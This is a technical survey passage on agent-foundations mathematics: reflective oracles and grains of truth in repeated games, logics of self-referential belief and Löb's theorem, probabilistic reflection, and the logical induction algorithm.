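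*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Strategy g_t cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent uses some g_t does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This best response is also one of the strategies g_t, so it stays in the class for any prior over the class. If one adds tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. For two decades, researchers knew only small examples like the class of g_t strategies and several impossibility theorems.

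### A machine that does the opposite

Fallenstein and colleagues remove the conflict with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Suppose a machine M obtains its own source code by quining and queries the oracle about whether M is more likely to output 1 than 0. M then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so a deterministic oracle is wrong whichever answer it gives.

A reflective oracle takes a machine T, an input x and a rational number p, and returns 1 or 0. T may itself call the oracle, and each call uses fresh randomness. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle must satisfy two conditions:

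- If T outputs 1 on x with probability above p, the oracle returns 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability above 1 − p, the oracle returns 0.

If neither condition applies, it may return either answer, with any probabilities. When T always halts with output 0 or 1, this happens only if the probability of 1 is exactly p.

Let a be the probability that the oracle returns 1 when M queries it about M itself with p = ½. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above ½, the first condition would require a = 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − a were below ½, the second condition would require a = 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a = ½ and M outputs 1 with probability ½, the threshold at which the oracle may randomise. A machine that does the same with p = 0.3 must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must return 1 on that query with probability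 0.7.

A machine can narrow down another machine's output probability, or its own, by querying the oracle repeatedly. For M, the oracle returns 1 at p = 0.4 and 0 at p = 0.6. Each further query halves the interval, but no finite number of queries shows that the probability is exactly one half, so a machine cannot use the oracle to rebuild the paradox.

### Existence and limit-computability

For M alone, we can find a consistent oracle by drawing a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability a that the oracle now returns 1, and the vertical axis shows the values that the two conditions then allow for this probability. If a is below one half, M mostly outputs 1, so the only allowed value is 1. If a is above one half, the only allowed value is 0. At exactly one half, every value from 0 to 1 is allowed. These values form a vertical segment that connects the two other parts of the graph,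 so the graph crosses the diagonal, where the old and new values agree.

The general proof does this for all machines and queries at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives it in detail. Each point in the space used by the proof assigns an answer probability to every query and an output distribution to every machine at every stage of its computation. Each point also has a set of permitted revisions. The revised answers must obey the threshold rule, and the revised output distributions must follow from one step of computation. For example, a machine about to flip a fair coin gets the average of the distributions at its two possible next stages. Each set of permitted revisions is non-empty, closed and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), and the sets vary without breaks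 from point to point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, then guarantees a point that is among its own permitted revisions. The answer probabilities at that point form a reflective oracle.

This proof gives no method for finding an oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that for each answer probability, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value, though nobody may know how long that takes. Halting is a simpler example. We can guess that a program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running, we cannot tell whether the guess will change.

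Their algorithm searches a tree of partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle answers the first k queries with probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). The algorithm runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects any partial oracle that already violates the conditions. Each level has finitely many candidates, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that some infinite branch is never rejected.

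Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can use every reflective oracle to determine which programs halt. If a machine never halts, the oracle can divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion, as if the machine had produced an output. This also turns every defective hypothesis in Solomonoff's class into a proper probability distribution, whose forecasts a machine with the oracle can approximate to any desired accuracy.

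### From one game to unknown games

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build an agent for a single decision. Suppose action 0 pays $20, with utility 1, and action 1 pays $15, with utility 0.75. Let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

In this example, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half and uses the answer as its action. The answer is 0, so the agent takes the $20. If the world contains other such agents, E can run their programs without looping, because each program makes a single oracle call.

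They prove that the strategies of such players in a one-shot game form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions on the players' queries. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, and each player treats the other as an ordinary part of the environment. The theorem assumes that the players know the game and one another's programs. It also assumes a given model of what each action would cause, obtained by replacing the output of the agent's program, and so assumes a solution to Emmy's problem of working out her alternatives.

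Leike and colleagues studied players who must learn. Their class contains every policy that a machine with the oracle can compute, which includes every computable policy. A best response to a prior over the class is also in the class, because the oracle provides the forecasts and breaks ties between equally good actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a Bayesian agent can therefore have a grain of truth even when its environment contains equally powerful Bayesian agents.

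When the game is also unknown, a grain of truth is not enough for optimal play. A Bayesian agent that believes an action may cause permanent loss may avoid it forever and never learn that the belief was wrong. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. If all players do this, then for every ε > 0 they converge to play in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The extra exploration that makes this possible also requires the agent to take risks that are unwise according to its own beliefs.

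Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution for the Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They give one for infinitely repeated games with known, computable payoffs, where all players see each other's moves. Each player's prior is a mixture that dominates every strategy in the class and itself belongs to the class. With probability 1, play eventually approximates that of a near-equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. They do so even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, because that response may not be in the class, while one that lets the oracle break ties is.

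Some limit-computable Thompson-sampling strategies provably work in every computable game, even when the game is unknown to the players. The probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1, even if the players do not know at first that the others exist.

These theorems have to be reconciled with the older impossibility results. For many repeated games, John Nachbar's results rule out any class of policies that satisfies four conditions at once. The reflective class violates the condition that every randomising policy has a deterministic counterpart that always picks an action the randomising policy might plausibly take. The counterexample is a policy that goes through a list of all oracle machines and, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for machine t. Every deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere in the list, so at some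 step it takes an action that the counterexample is certain not to take.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random real numbers to the payoffs in matching pennies means exact ties almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and excludes arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the ties are exact.

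### Agents that predict their own actions

The players described so far predict their opponents but plan their own actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also has beliefs about its own policy. It chooses the action that looks best, assuming that its later actions will follow its model of itself. In their convergence argument, Catt and colleagues assumed that the resulting policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers possible, but they didn't provide such a class. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct one.

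*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to worlds with many agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent's action is therefore evidence about the rest of the universe and about any agents that resemble it. Two AI systems may resemble each other because they are copies of one model or because they found similar solutions to similar tasks. The prior favours such resemblance because a program for a universe with two similar agents is shorter, since it can describe their shared features just once.

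This changes how the agent acts. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent assigns probability 0.9 to the other making the same choice, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence in this way, so it favors cooperation. Causal decision theory, which Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use, holds the other player's choice fixed, so defection yields 1 more in either case. Unlike FairBots, evidential agents can cooperate without a proof about each other's source code.

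Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth converge, to within any ε > 0, to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. They then use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition and whose hypotheses include all computable universes.

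The convergence theorem does not guarantee that copies cooperate. With the payoffs above, an agent defects unless it assigns a probability above three quarters to the other matching its choice. Two copies that always defect only ever observe mutual defection. Because neither ever cooperates, their beliefs about what the other does when they cooperate still depend on their priors.

### Learning part of a pattern

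All these results require a hypothesis that covers the whole environment, but often only part of the environment follows a rule that a program could state. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn this rule if the adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits. A normalised version of the predictor does learn the rule.

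Kusum, in a fellowship project report, proves a more general result for a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle. A partial model gives computable lower and upper limits for the probability that the next bit is 1, which may depend on the preceding bits. For the odd bits above, the limits are 0 and 1, so the model leaves them open. Let d_t be the distance by which the predictor's forecast at step t lies outside the limits. For any true distribution that respects the limits,

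2 E[Σ_t d_t²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2,

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program for the two limits and C is a constant that does not depend on them. If K(l, u) + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the limits by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over the whole infinite sequence. The true distribution need not be computable, even with the oracle.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy. The copy makes the same forecast when it lies within the limits, and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. Since the oracle makes the predictor's forecasts available to other machines, the corrected copy is also in the hypothesis class. By dominance, the copy can beat the original by only a bounded amount, so the original cannot keep making forecasts that need large corrections. This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because its hypotheses cannot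 in general use the predictor's forecasts.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, the long-run frequency of 1s at those steps approaches that range, with forecasts near the ends of the range given less weight. Logical inductors have a related property. Kusum's theorems are only about prediction, so they do not show that an agent with these forecasts would act well.

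### What the oracle assumes

No reflective oracle is computable, and limit-computability offers little practical help. Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computing program to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time to get a provisional answer, but the program gives no indication of how close that answer is to the limit. Level 10 of their search tree already has about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers to the first ten queries. Like Shannon's chess player, these results can define what a practical method should approximate, but they do not provide such a method.

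All the players must also use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle can settle which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers approach each other and must both keep left or keep right. One reflective oracle leads both to keep left, and another leads them to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles and each assumes the other shares its own, they may collide. The equilibrium theorem therefore assumes part of the coordination it seems to explain. Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify for players in general. They find it more reasonable within a single agent that models itself, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

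Finally, the truth must lie in the class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, object that this assumption fails when the environment contains agents at least as powerful as the learner. They regard the grain-of-truth problem as open despite the progress with reflective oracles, because nobody has found a general and natural class that contains its own learner. Wyeth and colleagues say they have solved it. The disagreement seems to be about whether a class defined by a shared, uncomputable oracle counts as natural, and the theorems are not in dispute.

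### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption that the true environment is in the learner's hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, rather than a single distribution. It can specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open, so the learner does not have to fully model an opponent more complex than itself. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set.

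Suppose an agent can repeatedly pull one of two levers. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, which may vary from one pull to the next, and the second gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The worst-case expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent pulls the second.

Kosoy and Pathak study learning in problems of this kind, which they call robust bandits. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, one of which is true, but does not know which. In each round, it chooses an action x, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis h allows for x, and the learner sees the outcome y and receives the reward r(x, y). The worst-case value of h is

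V_h = max_x min_{P ∈ h(x)} E_{y∼P}[r(x, y)].

The learner's regret after T rounds is T × V_h minus its expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's expected average reward eventually approaches or exceeds what it could have guaranteed had it known h from the start.

This standard is less demanding than the usual one. If the first lever in fact pays with probability 0.9 every time, an agent that always pulls the second has no regret, although it earns 0.4 less per round than it could. A weaker form of the truth assumption also remains, because the class must still contain a correct partial description.

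In exchange, some of these problems are tractable. For a class with linear rewards and linear constraints on the average outcome, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But they show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves them. A bandit problem is also much simpler than AIXI's problem, because the learner's choice in one round does not affect which rewards are available in the next.

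## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A machine with a reflective oracle can estimate its own output probabilities. Logicians have studied a more general form of self-knowledge, a reasoner's beliefs about which sentences it believes. Löb's theorem limits these beliefs much as it limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

### The standard logics of belief and knowledge

Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The standard logic of belief, KD45, adds four axioms to propositional logic:

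- Distribution: B(φ → χ) → (Bφ → Bχ).
- Consistency: Bφ → ¬B¬φ.
- Positive introspection: Bφ → BBφ.
- Negative introspection: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ.

It also has the rule of necessitation, which lets one infer Bφ from any theorem φ. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, has distribution, negative introspection and necessitation for K, and the truth axiom Kφ → φ. Positive introspection for K follows from these.

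A KD45 agent trusts each of its own beliefs, in the sense that B(Bφ → φ) is a theorem for every φ. If the agent believes φ, it also believes the weaker claim Bφ → φ. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ, so it also believes Bφ → φ, which ¬Bφ implies.

Necessitation, distribution and positive introspection have the same form as the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3. Smullyan (1986), in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves*, used this parallel to turn theorems about formal systems into theorems about reasoners by replacing proof with belief. Löb's argument needs only one more thing, a self-referential sentence, which the diagonal lemma provides in arithmetic. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan puts his reasoners on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a native's statement can serve as the self-referential sentence.

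Suppose a native tells a sick visitor, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, your cure will work." The native is a knight exactly if this statement is true. With k for "the native is a knight" and c for "the cure will work", the visitor therefore believes k ↔ (Bk → c). Suppose he also believes that the cure will work if he believes it will (Bc → c), perhaps because he has heard of the placebo effect. He can then reason, "If I come to believe that the native is a knight, I will believe what he told me. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. I will then conclude that the cure will work, and so it will work. But that is what the native said, so he is a knight." The visitor then believes that the native is a knight, and he concludes that the cure will work.

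This is harmless when a belief can make itself true. But an engineer might accept "if I believe this bridge is safe, then it is safe" only because she considers herself careful. With a suitable self-referential sentence, the same reasoning would make her believe the bridge is safe without inspecting it. A KD45 agent accepts such a conditional for every sentence, including contradictions, so it would believe everything and violate the consistency axiom. An S5 agent would know every sentence, and by the truth axiom every sentence would then be true.

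KD45 and S5 are consistent because no sentence in their languages refers to itself. Their belief and knowledge operators, B and K, attach directly to sentences. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, contrasts this with treating belief as a predicate that applies to the names of sentences. He favours a self-referential language for intelligent reasoners because it lets them express thoughts such as "I have a false belief".

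Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, also argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-reference. He points out that logicians already define common knowledge self-referentially: φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. This example is too weak to support his claim. Adding common knowledge to S5 causes no contradiction because the defined term never occurs under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional, whereas Löb's sentence does refer to itself in this way. The better argument is that an agent able to reason about arithmetic and its own source code can form Löb's sentence whether or not its designers want it to.

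### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that combine belief and knowledge. Both keep distribution and necessitation, the consistency axiom for belief and the truth axiom for knowledge, and both say that whatever the agent knows, it believes. Both drop positive and negative introspection. This blocks Löb's derivation at the step from □ψ to □□ψ. In place of introspection, each has a weaker axiom that links belief to knowledge:

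- In LSED^R, the "reasonable" logic, Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
- In LSED^S, the "supported" logic, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. The agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

The supported logic is weaker, since an agent that knows it does not know φ also believes that it does not know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bφ → BKφ, under which an agent takes all its beliefs to be knowledge. Because knowledge implies belief, that axiom would bring back positive introspection and, with it, Löb's theorem.

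The drawback is that agents can be unaware of what they believe or know. Suppose Alice considers two situations possible. The door is locked in both, but in one she believes it is open. She then believes that the door is locked without believing that she believes it. She may also know something without knowing that she knows it. Ahrenbach finds this realistic for people, but it is a substantial limitation for an agent meant to check its own reasoning.

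Self-reference can make a logic of knowledge inconsistent even without introspection. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "I do not know this", so that λ ↔ ¬Kλ. If the agent knew λ, the truth axiom would make λ true, and then the agent would not know it. This proves ¬Kλ, and therefore λ. Necessitation then gives Kλ, a contradiction. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) discusses this result as the Kaplan–Montague paradox. The proof uses only the truth axiom and necessitation, which both of Ahrenbach's logics keep. His models show that positive introspection and Löb's theorem do not follow from his axioms, but both logics become inconsistent when the self-referential sentences he designed them for are added.

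A logic of belief without knowledge can be consistent even when sentences can refer to themselves. Cieśliński and colleagues study a theory of subjective probability in which sentences can refer to their own probabilities, and they prove that the theory is consistent. If "believes" means "gives probability 1", belief in this theory satisfies distribution, consistency and necessitation. A repair of Ahrenbach's logics could therefore leave the principles for belief unchanged and restrict either the truth axiom or the necessitation rule for knowledge.

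### Tarski's theorem

Truth seems to need both of the principles that make knowledge paradoxical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, Tarski required an adequate definition of truth to imply every sentence of the form

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

A truth predicate for a language must satisfy True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of that language. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. Tarski proved that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define such a predicate for its own language. The diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence G with G ↔ ¬True(⌜G⌝), which contradicts the requirement that G ↔ True(⌜G⌝).

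The most common response to the liar paradox is to define truth for one language in a stronger one, truth for that language in a third, and so on. An agent that reasons this way can never talk about the truth of everything it says. Another response is to leave the liar sentence neither true nor false. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz propose giving sentences probabilities instead. They object that the second approach doesn't limit how many sentences end up undefined, and that for a reasoner interested in itself, these include many ordinary and useful ones.

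### The probabilistic reflection principle

The formal setup adds a symbol Prob to the language of a base theory that includes arithmetic, so that Prob(⌜φ⌝) stands for the agent's probability for φ. The function P gives the agent's actual probabilities. P is coherent if there is a way to distribute a total weight of 1 over models of the base theory so that P(φ) is always the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P gives theorems of the base theory probability 1 and contradictions probability 0.

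Coherence does not make the agent right about itself. It could be certain of φ and also certain that Prob(⌜φ⌝) = 0. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reflection principle. For every sentence φ, including sentences that contain Prob, and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

In other words, the agent is certain of every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two rational numbers.

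Consider a sentence H that amounts to "my probability for this is below one half", so that H ↔ Prob(⌜H⌝) < ½. If P(H) is 0.4, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the agent is certain that Prob(⌜H⌝) lies between them too. That implies H, so P(H) would have to be 1. If P(H) is 0.6, the agent is certain that Prob(⌜H⌝) is above one half, which implies that H is false, so P(H) would have to be 0. The same reasoning excludes every value except ½.

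The contradiction disappears if the agent assigns H a probability of ½. The agent is then certain that its probability for H lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. Each interval includes values on both sides of ½, so none of them determines whether H is true. If the agent also had to be certain of the exact statement Prob(⌜H⌝) = ½, it would be certain that H is false, and the contradiction would return. A reflective oracle avoids its paradox in a similar way, because it can give either answer exactly at the threshold.

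Because of the imprecision, the agent cannot be sure that the numbers it reasons about are the ordinary ones. It gives probability ½ to the claim that Prob(⌜H⌝) is below ½, because that claim is equivalent to H. Yet for every positive integer n, it is certain that Prob(⌜H⌝) is within 1/n of ½. It must therefore put half of its probability on models in which Prob(⌜H⌝) falls short of ½ by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every 1/n. Models that contain infinitesimals are non-standard, meaning that their numbers are not just the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* traces the conflict with standard models to countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many non-overlapping sets add up to the probability of their union. A measure that obeys the rule only for finitely many sets can satisfy a version of the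 reflection principle without using non-standard models.

### Existence, and what the agent cannot believe

The proof that a reflective P exists resembles the one for reflective oracles. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a commentary on the paper, sketches the argument. For each coherent function P, f(P) is the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P's probabilities. Each f(P) is convex, and it is non-empty because one can take a model of the base theory and interpret Prob as P. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some P belongs to its own f(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

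The proof is non-constructive, and no program could compute a reflective P even roughly. A program that approximated P to within ¼ would return at least ¾ for every theorem and at most ¼ for the negation of every theorem. For a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, no program that always halts can separate theorems from negations of theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors, which are computable, learn about their own probabilities only with an error that vanishes over time.

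MIRI described the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The loophole is narrow, because Prob is a new symbol and the existence proof gives no arithmetical formula for it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) gives a related limit for the Gaifman–Snir framework, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No arithmetical formula can define such a probability function, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

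A reflective agent also cannot believe that it is reflective. Let J be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜J⌝) < 1, meaning that the agent's probability for J is below 1. If P(J) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore certain of J. So P(J) = 1, and the agent is certain that its probability for J is below 1. Now suppose it gave positive probability to the claim that Prob is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. Then some model would make both this claim and J true. In that model Prob(⌜J⌝) is below 1, so by the reflection principle Prob gives probability 1 to the statement that Prob(⌜J⌝) < 1. That statement is equivalent to J, so by coherence Prob(⌜J⌝) = 1, which is a contradiction. The agent must therefore give probability 0 to a claim that is true of its own probabilities. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states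 an impossibility result of this kind.

J also shows why the principle has to avoid statements about exact certainty. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that their theory becomes inconsistent with the added axiom that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. This axiom is positive introspection with certainty in place of belief. *How to express self-referential probability* keeps a form of introspection by stating it with a truth predicate, in a semantics where some sentences have no definite probability.

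### Löb's theorem for probable belief

Stuart Armstrong considered whether Löb's theorem still holds when belief means high probability. Suppose an agent believes φ when Prob(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 0.9. The probabilistic version of the theorem would be that if the agent's system proves

Prob(⌜φ⌝) ≥ 0.9 → φ,

then it proves φ.

Armstrong's counterexample takes φ to be a contradiction, ⊥. The system proves ¬⊥, so it can prove that the probability of ¬⊥ is above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that Prob(⌜⊥⌝) is below 0.1. It therefore proves the conditional Prob(⌜⊥⌝) ≥ 0.9 → ⊥, because the antecedent is refutable. But a consistent system does not prove ⊥, so the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false. Ordinary provability allows no such counterexample, because PA cannot prove that ⊥ is unprovable.

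When probability replaces provability, Löb's proof fails at positive introspection. Its self-referential sentence becomes L ↔ (Prob(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.9 → φ). If Prob(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.9, the agent can infer with near certainty that Prob(⌜L⌝) is above 0.89, or above 0.8999, but not that it is at least 0.9, which the next step of the proof requires. Rosser's predicate also violates a derivability condition, but Prob's violation is arbitrarily small.

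An agent can therefore trust its own high probabilities without having to believe everything. But the counterexample gives no reason to think that this trust is justified. The agent can prove the conditional for ⊥ only because it never gives ⊥ a high probability. For an ordinary uncertain sentence, it should not expect to prove that a probability of 0.9 guarantees truth, since about one in ten such sentences may be false. A positive result would have to show that an agent can compute suitable probabilities and has good reason to act on them.

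Using probability also does not avoid Gödel's second theorem. Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent extension of their theory can prove that everything it proves has probability 1. If it could, it would prove that if ⊥ is provable, ⊥ has probability 1. Since it also proves that ⊥ has probability 0, it would prove that ⊥ is unprovable, which is to prove its own consistency. The same argument applies if 1 is replaced with 0.9 or any other positive number, because the theory still proves that ⊥ has probability 0. An agent that reasons in such a theory therefore cannot justify even moderate confidence in whatever a successor proves in the same theory.

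## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

A coherent probability function gives every theorem probability 1, so it describes a reasoner who has worked out every consequence of the axioms. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Real reasoners have limited time, so they are often unsure of facts they could in principle calculate.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the digits of π as an example of logical uncertainty. Someone who knows how to compute π but has not done so may be unsure whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. Thinking alone can settle this question, unlike the question of how a coin landed. With no other information, a probability of about 10% seems reasonable.

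Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a sentence φ that arithmetic can prove or disprove. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If φ is true, arithmetic proves that 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, they must be certain of its negation. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Ian Hacking later proposed applying the rule only once someone has proved the implication, but this doesn't determine what probability to give φ before then.

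The Dutch book argument, the usual defence of the probability rules, has the same flaw. It holds that a person who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can win money from anyone who has not, so ignorance of arithmetic counts as irrational under this argument. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by considering only betting strategies that a program can compute efficiently.

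### Deduction, prices and traders

The logical induction framework starts with a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n, with each set containing all the earlier ones. For example, D_n might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a program that gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of that day's prices and all earlier prices. An efficient trader produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

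Garrabrant and colleagues use plausible worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that makes everything in D_n true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed. A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have there.

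A trader exploits the market if the trader's net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market that no efficient trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

A trader can profit from a pattern that the market misprices. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this as a general statement. For each particular n, PA can prove the sentence φ_n, "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", by running the program. Suppose also that the proof of φ_n appears on day 10n, and the market always prices φ_n at 80 cents on day n. The trader buys one share of φ_n on day n, waits for the proof, and then buys a share of that day's sentence.

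| Share | Day bought | Day proved | Lowest plausible net worth before the proof | Net worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 1 | 10 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
| φ₁₁ | 11 | 110 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| φ₁₁₁ | 111 | 1,110 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |

The trader never risks more than 80 cents and gains 20 cents per round without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

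Strategies must be continuous because sentences can refer to their own prices. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Traders can still approximate a sharp rule, for example by buying a full share at 85 cents or less, nothing at 90 cents or more, and a linearly decreasing fraction in between.

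### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and then finds prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing.

1. **List the traders.** No program can tell which programs run in polynomial time. But the algorithm can pair every program with every polynomial time limit and stop any program that exceeds its limit. The resulting list includes every efficient trader. The kth trader starts trading on day k.
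2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy scales down any order that could take its net worth below −b in a plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the orders. The copies' losses can then total at most Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2. If any one copy makes unbounded profits, a fixed fraction of these goes to the combined trader, which therefore also exploits the market.
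4. **Find the prices.** Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader orders, lowers it by the number it sells, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Since the orders are continuous in the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some that limit the day's possible profit to 2^(−n) dollars.

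The combined trader's profits over all days therefore total at most $1. It does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

### Properties of the prices

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. The limiting prices are coherent, and they equal 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes.

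A sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total on shares that would have unlimited value in worlds where the sentence is true. The limiting prices also give positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if there are infinitely many. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains how an earlier proposal, the modified Demski prior, did this for some infinite lists of axioms by sampling programs that print sentences.

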